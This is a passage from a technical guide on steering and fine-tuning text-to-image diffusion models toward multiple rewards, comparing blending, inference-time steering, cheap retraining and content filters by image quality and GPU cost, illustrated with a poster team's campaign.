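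Blending is riskier when the estimated excess is large. The excess is zero when only one reward has any weight, and it is usually largest near equal weights. It stays small if the two rewards rise and fall together. Halving β quadruples the excess but only doubles the useful reward term, E[r/β]. The expansion becomes unreliable at very low β, and the β of 0.1 in Cheng and colleagues' experiments is low enough that only measurement can show how well blending works.

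DB-MPA runs one network per reward at every step, so two rewards double the generation time. A variant called DB-MPA-LS (for LoRA sampling) avoids this by picking one LoRA at random at each step, with the preference weights as the probabilities. If the steps are small, the image hardly changes between picks, so the LoRAs' effects average out. Cheng and colleagues prove that the two methods' image distributions become the same as the step size approaches zero.

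Samplers take a limited number of steps, so the split between LoRAs can be uneven. With two equally weighted LoRAs and 50 steps, each usually gets 18 to 32 steps, which is probably even enough. With a distilled model that takes four steps, there is a one-in-eight chance that a single LoRA gets all four and controls the whole image.

The third algorithm, DB-KLA, changes the regularisation strength by blending a fine-tuned model with the base model, much as DeRaDiff does. In a test with ImageReward on Stable Diffusion 1.5, its average reward closely followed that of models retrained at each strength. Picking between the two models at random doesn't work for every strength, because going beyond the trained strength gives the base model a negative weight, which can't be a probability.

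Both adjustments are weighted sums of predictions, so a program could make them together:

f = (1 − λ)·f_base + λ·(w₁·f₁ + w₂·f₂)

Here λ is the strength multiplier from the previous section. With two rewards, this method runs three networks per step. Cheng and colleagues tested the two adjustments separately, not together.

### How close blending comes to separate training

The main experiment by Cheng and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with two rewards, ImageReward and the attractiveness score VILA. They trained with DPOK on 25 DrawBench prompts about coloured objects, such as a red car, using about 96,000 generated images per model. They also trained a separate model for each weighting, then tested all the models on 1,000 new prompts that GPT-4 wrote in the same style.

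The table shows how much each method raised the weighted reward above the base model's, calculated from the published scores. The last row uses whichever single-reward model has the higher weighted reward, without any blending.

| Method | ImageReward weight 0.2 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.8 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each weighting | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 5.46 |
| DB-MPA | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 11.11 |
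| DB-MPA-LS | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 5.64 |
| Rewarded soup | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 5.46 |
| Better single-reward model | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 5.46 |

DB-MPA achieved at least 92% of the gain from separate training at all three weightings, and random picking did almost as well in half the time. The rewarded soup did worse than one of the two models it averages.

The last row also shows that blending helps mainly when the rewards have similar weights. When one reward has 80% of the weight, the model trained on that reward alone does about as well as DB-MPA, and even separate training adds little, so a team that strongly favors one reward may not need blending.

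The weighted total can hide a real difference, however. With a weight of 0.2 on ImageReward, DB-MPA's blended model and the separately trained model both scored 0.38 on VILA, but the blended model scored 0.05 on ImageReward and the separately trained model scored 0.24. The blended model therefore followed its prompts noticeably less well, but this barely affected the total because ImageReward had such a small weight.

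Separate training isn't a strict upper limit either. The model trained with a weight of 0.8 on ImageReward scored 0.43 on that reward, while the model trained on ImageReward alone scored 0.41. A difference that small may be variation between runs.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 550 GenEval prompts for training and 700 new ones for testing. At equal weights, DB-MPA scored 0.13 on ImageReward and 0.47 on VILA, while the soup scored −0.09 and 0.21. They didn't train separate models for each weighting this time, so the evidence that blending nearly matches retraining comes only from the 25 colour prompts.

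The GenEval results also show why the total is a poor guide to balance. The model trained only on VILA scored −0.19 on ImageReward and 0.83 on VILA, for an equally weighted total of 0.32, slightly above DB-MPA's 0.30, because VILA was easier to raise. Blending is meant to produce attractive images that also match the prompt, but the VILA-only model did no better than the base model on ImageReward.

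One of three further, smaller tests combined VILA with a reward for images that compress into small JPEG files, which favours smooth pictures with little detail. A model trained only on compressibility scored 1.52 on that reward and −0.40 on VILA. With the two rewards weighted equally, DB-MPA scored 1.00 on compressibility and 0.18 on VILA, while the soup scored only 0.30 and 0.02.

Another test increased the number of rewards from two to four, all with equal weights. DB-MPA's average gain per reward fell only from 0.46 to 0.41, while the soup's fell from 0.14 to 0.05. DB-MPA-LS fell from 0.45 to 0.38, so random picking remained a good tradeoff with four LoRAs.

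The test on SDXL, a much larger model, used a single prompt, "an orange colored sandwich". DB-MPA again did much better than the soup. With the two rewards weighted equally, it scored 0.25 and 0.55, while the soup scored −0.10 and 0.27. The rewards hardly conflicted on this prompt, since training on ImageReward alone raised the VILA score from 0.01 to 0.42. The result is therefore weak evidence of how blending would perform on SDXL across many prompts.

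### Blending without the approximation

*Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* objects to DB-MPA's approximation and to its assumption that every model adds the same amount of noise at each step. It proposes MSDDA, which trains each model on the paper's step-level objective, making the combination exact in theory. MSDDA then merges the models' Gaussians at each step using DeRaDiff's formulas, with the preference weights in place of 1 − λ and λ.

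If all the variances are equal, the mean is w₁·μ₁ + w₂·μ₂ + …, which is what DB-MPA computes. Given the same fine-tuned models and the same sampler, MSDDA and DB-MPA would then produce the same images. MSDDA's theoretical advantage therefore depends on training the models with its own objective.

The proof of exactness doesn't cover the models tested, because the researchers trained them with DPOK, which rewards the finished images of the model being trained. They also gave the two models' samplers different noise settings (1.0 and 0.8) and left DB-MPA out of the comparison because it can't handle unequal variances. A team can avoid unequal variances by using the same noise setting for every model.

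The results still support averaging models' predictions rather than their network weights. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately on ImageReward and VILA and generated 32 images for each of 25 test prompts. With the two objectives weighted equally, MSDDA, which averages predictions, scored 0.61 on ImageReward and 0.26 on VILA. A soup of the same two models, which averages their network weights, scored 0.38 and 0.04. With a weight of 0.8 on ImageReward, both methods scored 0.65 on it, and MSDDA scored slightly higher on VILA (0.02 against −0.12).

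The paper also derives a version of Diffusion-DPO for its objective, so a team could train each model from stored preference pairs. The loss has an extra term that lets the model move further from the base model on preferred images than on rejected ones. The experiments don't use this loss, so its practical value is unknown.

### One model for every weighting

Golan, Finkelson and colleagues (2026), in *ParetoSlider*, train a single model that takes the preference weights as an input, alongside the prompt. The name refers to the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs at which no reward can rise without another falling. Training extends DiffusionNFT, which learns from finished images instead of step probabilities:

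1. For each prompt, the program draws random preference weights. It sometimes puts all the weight on one reward, because random draws would almost never do so.
2. The model generates a group of images with those preference weights as an input.
3. The program scores each image on every reward and compares it with the rest of the group, one reward at a time.
4. It computes a separate loss for each reward and adds the losses together, using the preference weights.

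An added network turns the weight given to each objective into adjustments throughout the image model. It has about seven million parameters, less than 0.5% of the number in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A version that adjusted only the model's output was prone to reward hacking.

Keeping the rewards separate until the last step solves a problem of scale. If the program adds the raw rewards first and then normalises the total, the rewards count in the ratio

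(w₁ · spread of r₁) : (w₂ · spread of r₂)

If two rewards have equal weights but spreads of 0.1 and 1, the second counts ten times as much as the first. Developers often correct for this difference by trial and error. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* describes a model trained on three rewards at once, with coefficients of 10 for PickScore, 2 for HPSv2 and 0.05 for the aesthetic score, chosen after trying a few settings.

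Training one model to cover all the weightings adds very little training time. On six A100s, Golan and colleagues measured 17.3 minutes per epoch for a model with fixed weights. Giving the model the weights as an input added 0.7 minutes per epoch with two rewards and 1.3 minutes with three. Over the 12 epochs they used, the three-reward version would take about 22 GPU-hours, while 66 separate fixed-weight runs would take about 1,370. Neither figure includes the six-epoch warm start on CLIPScore and PickScore.

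The main test trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two opposed goals, photorealism and looking like a sketch. Golan and colleagues compared ParetoSlider with DB-MPA and a rewarded soup, both built from the same pair of single-reward models, at 21 weightings. They also trained separate models for five weightings. Each cell gives the photorealism score and then the sketch score, from judges that didn't supply the training rewards:

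| Method | Sketch weight 0 | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.75 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoSlider | 0.63 / 0.14 | 0.62 / 0.14 | 0.50 / 0.16 | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.16 / 0.20 |
| DB-MPA | 0.65 / 0.13 | 0.56 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.16 | 0.10 / 0.17 | 0.07 / 0.19 |
| Rewarded soup | 0.65 / 0.13 | 0.59 / 0.14 | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 0.07 / 0.19 |
| Separate models | 0.65 / 0.13 | 0.12 / 0.18 | 0.10 / 0.19 | 0.07 / 0.20 | 0.07 / 0.19 |

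At equal weights, ParetoSlider has twice DB-MPA's photorealism score and the same sketch score. Part of that gap arises because the two methods respond differently to the weights. With a sketch weight of 0.35, DB-MPA scores 0.45 for photorealism and 0.16 for sketch. It is fairer to compare the best photorealism score each method reaches, under any weighting, at the same sketch score. At a sketch score of 0.18, ParetoSlider reaches 0.38, the soup 0.25 and DB-MPA 0.09.

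The soup therefore beats DB-MPA in part of this test, although it lost badly in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. The Jensen gap should be large here because the goals are directly opposed and the KL penalty was very weak (a coefficient of 0.0001). This could explain the different result, but it is only a guess because the base model and training method also changed. A team with conflicting rewards should try both methods, since doing so takes no extra training.

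The separate models in the table are a weak comparison. All three that mixed the rewards produced mostly sketches, even the one with 75% of the weight on photorealism. They were trained on a fixed weighted sum of the rewards, so a difference in scale between the rewards may have caused this. ParetoSlider's lead over them therefore doesn't show that one flexible model can beat a model tuned well for a single weighting.

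With all of these sliders, equal steps in weight change the image by unequal amounts. ParetoSlider's photorealism score falls from 0.63 to 0.56 as the sketch weight rises from 0 to 0.45, then to 0.30 by a weight of 0.6. The soup makes a similar jump between weights of 0.3 and 0.4. DB-MPA changes the image most gradually, but that is little use if the intermediate images are worse. With any of these methods, a team should generate samples along the slider and label it by what they look like.

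Golan and colleagues also tried changing only the prompt, by having Gemini 3 rewrite it to ask for a photograph, a sketch or an even blend. They measured how much of the range of good trade-offs each method covered. ParetoSlider scored 0.024, prompt rewriting 0.011, the soup 0.010 and the separate models 0.007. When words can describe the balance, as they can for a style, it makes sense to try rewriting the prompt before training anything.

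The advantage was much smaller in image editing, where the model has to follow an instruction while preserving the original picture. On the same kind of measure, ParetoSlider scored 0.169 with FLUX.1 Kontext, compared with 0.167 for five separately trained models and 0.162 for changing the strength of text guidance. The standard errors are about 0.023, so these scores are effectively equal. ParetoSlider still replaced five training runs with one, and the researchers report that strong guidance caused visible artefacts. For video, they trained the 19-billion-parameter LTX-2 to move between photorealism and animation, but they show only example frames.

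### Trade-offs that no weighting produces

All these methods can only combine rewards that someone has already trained for. Even some reasonable requests that involve only those rewards don't correspond to any set of preference weights.

Suppose the model can make three kinds of poster. One scores 1 for style and 0 for legibility, another scores 0 for style and 1 for legibility, and a compromise scores 0.4 on both. The compromise's weighted total is 0.4 at every weighting. One of the other two always has a total of at least 0.5, so with a low β the model will hardly ever make the compromise. At equal weights, it will mostly make a mix of stylish, illegible posters and legible ones with no style.

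Golan and colleagues acknowledge that weighted sums can't generally reach such trade-offs. They tried combining the losses differently, emphasising whichever objective was doing worst, but the model jumped between the two extremes instead of settling between them. They suspect that abrupt switches between objectives disrupted training.

Another solution is to reward the compromise directly, such as by using the lower of each poster's two scores as the reward. That needs another training run, because no weighted sum of the original rewards equals their minimum. A team can check for this problem by looking at the scores of individual images. If the averages look balanced but few images score well on both rewards, changing the weights probably won't help.

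### Choosing a way to combine rewards

The table compares the procedures for three rewards in steps of 0.1:

| Procedure | Training runs | Networks run per denoising step | To add a fourth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each weighting | 66 | 1 | 220 more runs |
| Rewarded soup | 3 | 1 | 1 more run |
| DB-MPA or MSDDA | 3 | 3 | 1 more run and a fourth network per step |
| DB-MPA-LS | 3 | 1 | 1 more run |
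| ParetoSlider | 1 | 1 | A new run on all four rewards |

The extra generation time rarely cancels out the training time saved. If each additional network adds ten seconds to an SDXL image, DB-MPA with three rewards adds 20 seconds. At that rate, generating about 3.8 million images would use up the 21,168 GPU-hours saved by training three models instead of 66. DB-MPA-LS avoids most of the extra generation time, so it is the better default for models that use LoRA and take many denoising steps.

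ParetoSlider suits a product where each user sets their own balance among a fixed list of rewards. It is less convenient when the list keeps changing, because each new reward requires retraining the shared model. Single-reward LoRAs are easier to add, remove or replace.

The pop-art team has two rewards and a client who can't yet say how to balance them, so it could train one LoRA for each reward. That takes 672 GPU-hours instead of the 5,040 in the original plan. Blending both LoRAs with the base model would let the team show the client all 15 combinations of weighting and strength. Generating 100 posters for each combination would take 12.5 GPU-hours, at 30 seconds an image with three networks.

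Training at the lowest β under consideration makes it easier to imitate higher values, but it also makes blending less accurate. The team should check an equally weighted blend first, since errors are likely to be largest there. If its posters look worse than those from either LoRA alone, the team could train one more model at equal weights, for a total of only 1,008 GPU-hours.

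## Meeting a new objective: retrain, or steer at generation

The pop-art client wants its next campaign to look like Japanese woodblock prints. Because the posters will hang near schools, none may show alcohol. The team has LoRAs for pop art and general appeal, but no mixture of the two will produce woodblock prints or keep alcohol out of the images.

Rewriting the prompt needs no training, so it makes sense to try that first. If the results are still too weak, the team can fine-tune the model again or steer it, which means pushing each image towards the new reward during generation without changing the model's weights. Steering avoids a training run for each new objective but requires extra compute for every image.

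### The same target, reached during generation

Steering and fine-tuning both aim at the ideal distribution p*. In their tutorial, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, show that the common steering methods all approximate the same denoising step:

p*(x_{t−1} | x_t) ∝ p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t) · exp( V(x_{t−1}) )

V(x_t) = log E[ exp(r(x₀)/β) | x_t ]

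The value function V rates a noisy image by the finished images it could still become. Its gradient is the control term. Computing this term exactly is too slow, so the methods differ mainly in how they estimate V.

Best-of-N sampling generates N finished images and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it doesn't need V. If one image in 100 is good enough, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of finding at least one. The method works badly when good images are very rare. *Training-Free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons* (Yeh, Lee and Chen, 2024) reports that random sampling from Stable Diffusion 1.4 did not exceed an aesthetic score of about 6.5, even after 800 reward queries and more than ten minutes.

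Uehara and colleagues point out that steering is easy to set up and also works on a model that has already been fine-tuned. They argue that it can make fuller use of an accurate reward, because fine-tuning first has to convert the reward into training data and may lose information in doing so. Steering's main disadvantage is slower generation. One remedy is to train a model to imitate the steered one, which is itself a form of fine-tuning.

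### Following the reward's gradient

If the reward is differentiable, the program can use its gradient at each denoising step:

1. The diffusion network takes the noisy image and predicts the finished one in a single jump.
2. The decoder turns the prediction into pixels, and the reward model scores it.
3. Backpropagation carries the score back through the reward model, the decoder and the diffusion network, which shows how a small change to the noisy image would affect it.
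4. The program adds a multiple of this gradient to the network's usual prediction and takes the step.

The predicted image is an average of everything the noisy image could become, so early scores can be misleading. For example, a noisy image might be equally likely to become a poster with a black background or one with a white background, each of which would score 8. The noisy image's true value at β = 1 is then also 8. But the predicted image has a grey background and might score only 2, so the gradient could push generation away from a good start. The error is usually largest in the early steps, which determine the layout.

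*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (Go, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested a widely used form of gradient guidance called diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. With CLIP as the reward, the CLIP score rose from 28.9 to 33.0, but ImageReward fell from 0.95 to 0.50 and the aesthetic score from 5.31 to 4.80. Steering can therefore over-optimise a reward, as fine-tuning can. If the team uses CLIP to score how well a poster matches the words "woodblock print", it will need a second measure when steering too.

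Each DPS image took 52 seconds, but some older methods are far slower. In Yeh and colleagues' tests, Universal Guidance took 55 minutes per image, and its images scored worse than unsteered ones on all four reward models. DOODL, which uses the reward's gradient to adjust the noise, took 18 minutes to raise the aesthetic score from 5.34 to 5.59, while the ImageReward score fell from 0.00 to −0.68.

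### Searching over the noise

Yeh and colleagues' own method, Demon, doesn't need a gradient. It works with samplers that add fresh noise at every step, and it tries to find noise that leads to a better image. With 16 candidates, one step goes as follows:

1. The program draws 16 random noises and uses each to take the same denoising step, which gives 16 slightly different noisy images.
2. It finishes each image without adding more noise, and the reward scores the results.
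3. It gives each noise a weight, depending on how far its score R_k is above or below the average.
4. It combines the noises into one and uses that to take the real step.

The weights and the combined noise are

b_k = tanh( (R_k − mean) / τ )

z* = √D · (Σ b_k z_k) / ‖Σ b_k z_k‖

D is the number of values in the noise, and τ is usually the standard deviation of the scores. With four candidates scoring 20, 21, 22 and 23, the weights are about −0.87, −0.42, 0.42 and 0.87. A negative weight reverses the noise, which makes bad candidates useful too, because if a noise makes the image worse, its opposite will probably make it better. The second formula rescales the result because random noise with D values almost always has a length close to √D. Without rescaling, the combined noise in this example would be about 37% too long.

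The table shows some of the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. For best-of-N, each score comes from choosing images by that reward alone.

| Method | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.34 | 0.00 | 0.202 | 0.216 | 5 seconds |
| Best-of-N | 6.32 | 1.69 | 0.218 | 0.291 | 18 minutes |
| Demon, aesthetic reward | 7.35 | −0.03 | 0.211 | 0.257 | 18 minutes |
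| Demon, all four rewards | 6.53 | 1.81 | 0.236 | 0.356 | 18 minutes |

Demon makes better use of the 18 minutes than best-of-N, but it is still 216 times slower than ordinary generation. It spends most of that time finishing candidate images just to score them. A consistency model, a distilled network that finishes an image in one step, makes each score much faster to compute but less accurate. In five minutes, the version with the consistency model reached an aesthetic score of 7.27, compared with 6.72 for the standard version, because it could run four times as many denoising steps.

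The reward can be anything that ranks images. Yeh and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini compare candidates in pairs, then scored about the top eight of 16 as +1 and the rest as −1. In another test, one of the researchers tried to match a photograph of a cat by picking a favourite image at each step. The image's similarity to the photograph, on a scale where 1 is identical, rose from about 0.6 to 0.71.

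The team could use one of these commercial models to check whether each candidate shows alcohol. But yes-or-no results help only when they differ between candidates. If all 16 show alcohol, every score equals the average, so all the weights are zero and the search has no direction to follow.

### Scoring noisy images directly

Both approaches waste computation because ordinary reward models need a finished image. A value model estimates the final reward from a noisy one. Go and colleagues build a value model, StitchVM, by joining the early layers of the diffusion network, which can process noisy images, to the late layers of an existing reward model, which score quality. To choose where to join them, they test many pairs of layers and keep the pair whose activations match best after a linear transformation. They then train the connection and the reward layers on noisy images to predict the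 original reward model's score for the clean image.

This training uses unlabelled pictures, so it needs no new human preferences. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium it took 7.0 to 10.2 GPU-hours per reward at 512 by 512 pixels, and 24.2 to 32.3 at 1,024 by 1,024. Because the loss is squared error, the model learns the average reward E[r] instead of V. DB-MPA makes the same substitution to blend models.

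The table compares DPS with and without StitchVM:

| Reward | Method | Score on that reward | ImageReward | Seconds per image | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | No steering | 0.283 | 0.95 | – | – |
| HPSv2 | DPS | 0.335 | 0.96 | 52.8 | 56.4 |
| HPSv2 | DPS with StitchVM | 0.348 | 1.22 | 16.5 | 26.0 |
| CLIP | No steering | 28.86 | 0.95 | – | – |
| CLIP | DPS | 33.01 | 0.50 | 52.2 | 54.6 |
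| CLIP | DPS with StitchVM | 33.12 | 0.68 | 14.6 | 23.9 |

With HPSv2 as the reward, StitchVM saves 36.3 seconds per image, which makes up for its training time after 1,000 to 3,200 images, depending on the resolution of the training run. With CLIP as the reward, it reduces the drop in ImageReward score but doesn't prevent it, because estimating the CLIP reward more accurately doesn't correct the flaws in that reward.

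StitchVM also helps Feynman–Kac steering, which generates several images in parallel and, at intervals, copies the promising ones and drops the others. With four images and HPSv2 as the reward, the ordinary version scored 0.283, no better than picking the best of four finished images (0.284). With StitchVM, the method could test several next steps for each image with little compute, and the score rose to 0.303.

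A new reward or a different base model normally requires a new value model. CLIP may be an exception for new rewards because it compares images with text. A team that has stitched CLIP once could probably switch from "pop art" to "woodblock print" by changing the text.

*Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (Feng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) leaves the diffusion network intact and adds 32 extra tokens, called registers. The registers collect information from the network's layers but can't influence them, and a small network converts this information into a score. At a high noise level, the best version agreed with human choices 68.3% of the time, compared with 66.5% for DiNa-LRM, an earlier reward model built from a diffusion network. HPSv3, which judged clean images, reached 74.8%.

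Steering with the registers raised the HPSv3 score on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium from 8.55 to 10.70 and increased the time per image from 2.99 to 5.38 seconds. Steering only during the first 18 of 42 steps cut the time to 4.00 seconds and kept about 80% of the gain. Feng and colleagues also tried pushing by the same amount toward stronger text guidance. The score was then 8.50, so the improvement came from the direction the registers had learned, not just from the size of the push.

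In the same experiments, Demon raised HPSv3 only to 9.09, and on FLUX.1-dev it lowered the score from 9.89 to 9.56. But with ImageReward as the target, Demon scored higher than the registers on both models. A team choosing between them should therefore test both with its own reward.

### Steering by several new rewards

Clients who can't decide how to balance two new rewards may want to see a range of mixtures. Ordinary steering needs a separate search for each mixture, but *Sample Reward Soups* (2026) describes a way to share some of the work. The method starts all the mixtures from the same noise and runs a separate search for each reward. For the first 20 of 50 steps, it steers the mixtures by averaging the directions from these single-reward searches. The images are still similar at that stage, so scores for one are informative about the others. After that, the method queries the rewards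 separately for each mixture.

With two rewards, 11 mixtures (including the two single-reward ones) and 30 candidates per step, steering each mixture separately takes 30,000 reward queries per prompt. Sharing the first 20 steps across mixtures reduces this to 19,200. In the experiments, separate steering needed 1.8 times as many queries as the shared method to reach the same quality for two pairs of rewards, and 2.7 times as many for a third pair. The shared method also found better trade-offs than averaging the weights of fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 models. Sharing doesn't help someone who needs only one mixture.

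### Retraining for less

The case for steering depends on how much compute retraining takes, and some recent fine-tuning methods need only a small fraction of the 336 GPU-hours in the team's earlier budget. In *CRAFT*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SDXL on 100 images in about 4.0 H100-hours, and they report that their method is 11 to 220 times faster than competing methods.

Sun and colleagues selected the 100 images from about 50,000. They took 10,000 prompts, had a language model write four more detailed versions of each, and generated the images with the base model. They scored every image against its original prompt with HPSv2.1, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor. They kept a prompt only if a rewritten version produced an image that beat the original prompt's image on all three scores, then trained on the 100 images with the best combined scores. Training gives more weight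 to images that score well relative to others for the same prompt.

Generating and filtering the images took another 20.1 GPU-hours, which the headline comparison leaves out. The researchers give totals that include it, but only compare them with the most expensive methods. Here are the ratios for SDXL:

| Method | H100-hours | Times CRAFT's fine-tuning (4.0) | Times CRAFT's total (24.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
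| Diffusion-DPO | 638.1 | 160 | 26 |
| MaPO | 545.6 | 136 | 23 |
| SmPO | 120.1 | 30 | 5 |
| SPO | 63.0 | 16 | 2.6 |

CRAFT still takes the least compute, and it raised SDXL's ImageReward score on HPSv2 prompts from 0.82 to 1.31, compared with 1.04 for Diffusion-DPO and 1.10 for SPO. ImageReward wasn't used to choose the training images. But the GenEval counting score fell from 42.8 to 36.9. Picking the best 100 images also matters less than it might seem, since training on 500 random images from the filtered set worked almost as well.

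CRAFT uses existing reward models without retraining them. For a new objective, a team can replace the scoring program and reuse the old candidate images if they are still relevant. With reused images, the next run would take little more than the 4.0 GPU-hours of fine-tuning. The woodblock campaign would have to generate new candidates with prompts for woodblock prints, because few of the 50,000 existing images are likely to be in that style.

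Feng and colleagues also use their registers for training. At each denoising step, the program shifts the base model's usual step along the registers' gradient and trains a LoRA to reproduce the result, so the fine-tuned model learns to make the steered steps by itself. Flow-GRPO needed 14 to 33 times as many GPU-hours to reach the same HPSv3 score.

That comparison covers fine-tuning but not training the registers, for which Feng and colleagues don't give the GPU-hours. They trained the registers on 122,608 images ranked by existing reward models. A team that had to generate that many images itself, at 2.99 seconds each, would need another 102 GPU-hours. For each new reward, a team would also have to train a new scoring network on that reward's rankings, but it can reuse the same images.

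These experiments allow an unusually direct comparison of steering and fine-tuning, because the same registers supply the signal for both:

| Method | HPSv3, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | HPSv3, FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.55 | 9.89 |
| Steering with registers | 10.70 | 11.03 |
| Fine-tuning with registers | 11.57 | 12.38 |
| Fine-tuning with Flow-GRPO | 10.26 | 12.06 |

Steering achieved 71% of the fine-tuning gain on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 46% on FLUX.1-dev. It also beat Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, though a longer Flow-GRPO run might have matched it.

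Value models can also speed up existing training methods by scoring noisy images, which lets each rollout stop early. With StitchVM, Go and colleagues cut a DiffusionNFT run from 191.5 to 84.7 GPU-hours with nearly identical scores. Training value models for the two rewards would add another 20 GPU-hours, for a total of about 105.

### One user's taste

Retraining is harder to justify for individual users, because each one may have a different objective and want only a few images. A steering method could use per-user rewards like those in *Personalize at Test Time* without changing the shared model. Other methods put the user's taste into the model's input. Viper converts comments about images into preferred visual attributes and adds them to the prompt's numerical representation. InstantStyle uses a trained add-on to copy the style of a reference picture.

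*Instant Preference Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no training and only one picture that the user likes. Qwen-VL, a vision-language model with 72 billion parameters, generates keywords for the picture's style, mood, theme and visual elements. It then expands the user's prompt to match the keywords and assigns each object a position. The method adds the keywords' representation to the prompt's, keeping only the part perpendicular to the original prompt's representation so that the keywords don't overwrite what the user asked for.

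In a study with more than 20 people, participants chose the image that best matched the reference picture:

| Method | Share of votes (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 2.2 | 7 |
| Rewritten prompt only | 9.9 | 100 |
| InstantStyle | 13.9 | 10 |
| Viper | 15.8 | More than 180 |
| Instant Preference Alignment | 53.2 | 180 |

Three minutes per image is slow for a method that Li and colleagues describe as real-time, but it still takes much less computation than fine-tuning a model for one person. At 173 extra seconds per image, a user would have to make about 500 images before the extra time equaled CRAFT's 24.1 hours. This estimate is rough because a 72-billion-parameter model may need several GPUs. A reference picture also shows only what the user likes about that picture, so someone with varied tastes would have to supply a new one for each kind of image.

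### Adding a content rule

The ban on alcohol differs from a taste for woodblock prints because one violation can matter more than a slightly lower average score. Lamba and colleagues describe safety methods that fine-tune a model against a safety reward, and list alignment under changing norms as an open problem. The DRaFT experiment that removed people from farmers' market pictures shows that fine-tuning can add a content rule, but it covered only one scene, so it doesn't show how reliably the approach works across prompts.

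The formula for p* explains why reliability is a problem. Let q be the share of the base model's images that break the rule for a given prompt, and let c be the penalty for each violation. After ideal fine-tuning, the share is

q · exp(−c/β) / [ 1 − q + q · exp(−c/β) ]

With c/β = 5, a street café prompt that originally produces alcohol in 5% of images would do so in about one in 2,800. A crowded bar prompt that originally produces it in 90% of images would still do so in about one in 17, so the rule fails most often on prompts where alcohol was already common. A larger penalty reduces both rates, but training only approximates p* and may not have covered the prompts that lead to violations.

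A filter, which checks each finished image and replaces any that fail, is often a better way to enforce a hard rule. The program would need an average of 1.05 attempts per poster for the café prompt and ten for the bar prompt. At ten seconds an image, the extra café attempts add about half a second per poster, plus the time for the check. If the detector misses 2% of violations, about one accepted café poster in 950 would contain alcohol. The team can also change the rule the same day by changing the detector's instructions.

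Fine-tuning makes more sense when violations are common enough to waste many attempts, or when other people will run the model themselves and could remove a filter. A service can use both, with fine-tuning to make violations rare and a filter to catch most of the rest.

### How many images justify a training run

If steering adds s seconds of GPU time to each image, it uses as much compute as a training run after

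images = training GPU-hours × 3,600 / s

Cheaper training and slower steering both bring this break-even point down:

| Training run | GPU-hours | Steering adds 2.39 s (registers) | Steering adds 10 s | Steering adds 1,075 s (Demon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO on SDXL | 336 | 506,000 | 120,960 | 1,125 |
| CRAFT on SDXL | 24.1 | 36,300 | 8,676 | 81 |
| CRAFT with reused candidates | 4.0 | 6,000 | 1,440 | 13 |

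These comparisons are rough because the measurements come from different GPUs and base models, but they still show that there is much less reason to use slow steering when fine-tuning takes little compute. Demon makes sense for a single important picture or for a reward that no one has time to train on, but not for a campaign of hundreds of posters.

The table also leaves out the time to train a value model. Training StitchVM for HPSv2 at the higher resolution takes 32.3 GPU-hours, more than a complete CRAFT run. If CRAFT gives good enough results, steering with a newly trained StitchVM would therefore never save compute, however few images the team makes. A value model is easier to justify if the team can use it for several jobs, or if it already exists.

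GPU time isn't the only consideration:

- **Quality:** Steering and fine-tuning rarely give equally good images. In the register experiments, fine-tuning gained more on both base models.
- **Waiting time:** An extra ten seconds hardly matters for a batch that runs overnight, but it could ruin an interactive tool.
- **Labels:** Steering needs a reward as much as fine-tuning does. If no existing model can recognise what the client wants, someone has to judge images in either case.
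- **Failed runs:** A training budget has to allow for poor settings and repeated runs. With steering, the team can change the strength and see the result on the next image.

Steering is useful even when the team expects to fine-tune, because it can test the objective first. The team could steer 100 posters towards a higher CLIP score for "woodblock print" and show them to the client. At ten extra seconds an image, this would add about 17 minutes of GPU time. If brown paper and fake Japanese writing turn out to raise the score, the team would find out before paying for a training run.

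If the client likes the results, the choice depends on the size of the campaign. Steering 3,000 posters would add 8.3 GPU-hours, about a third of what a CRAFT run takes. Steering 20,000 would add 56 GPU-hours, so the team should fine-tune instead. In both cases, the team can use a filter for the alcohol rule.
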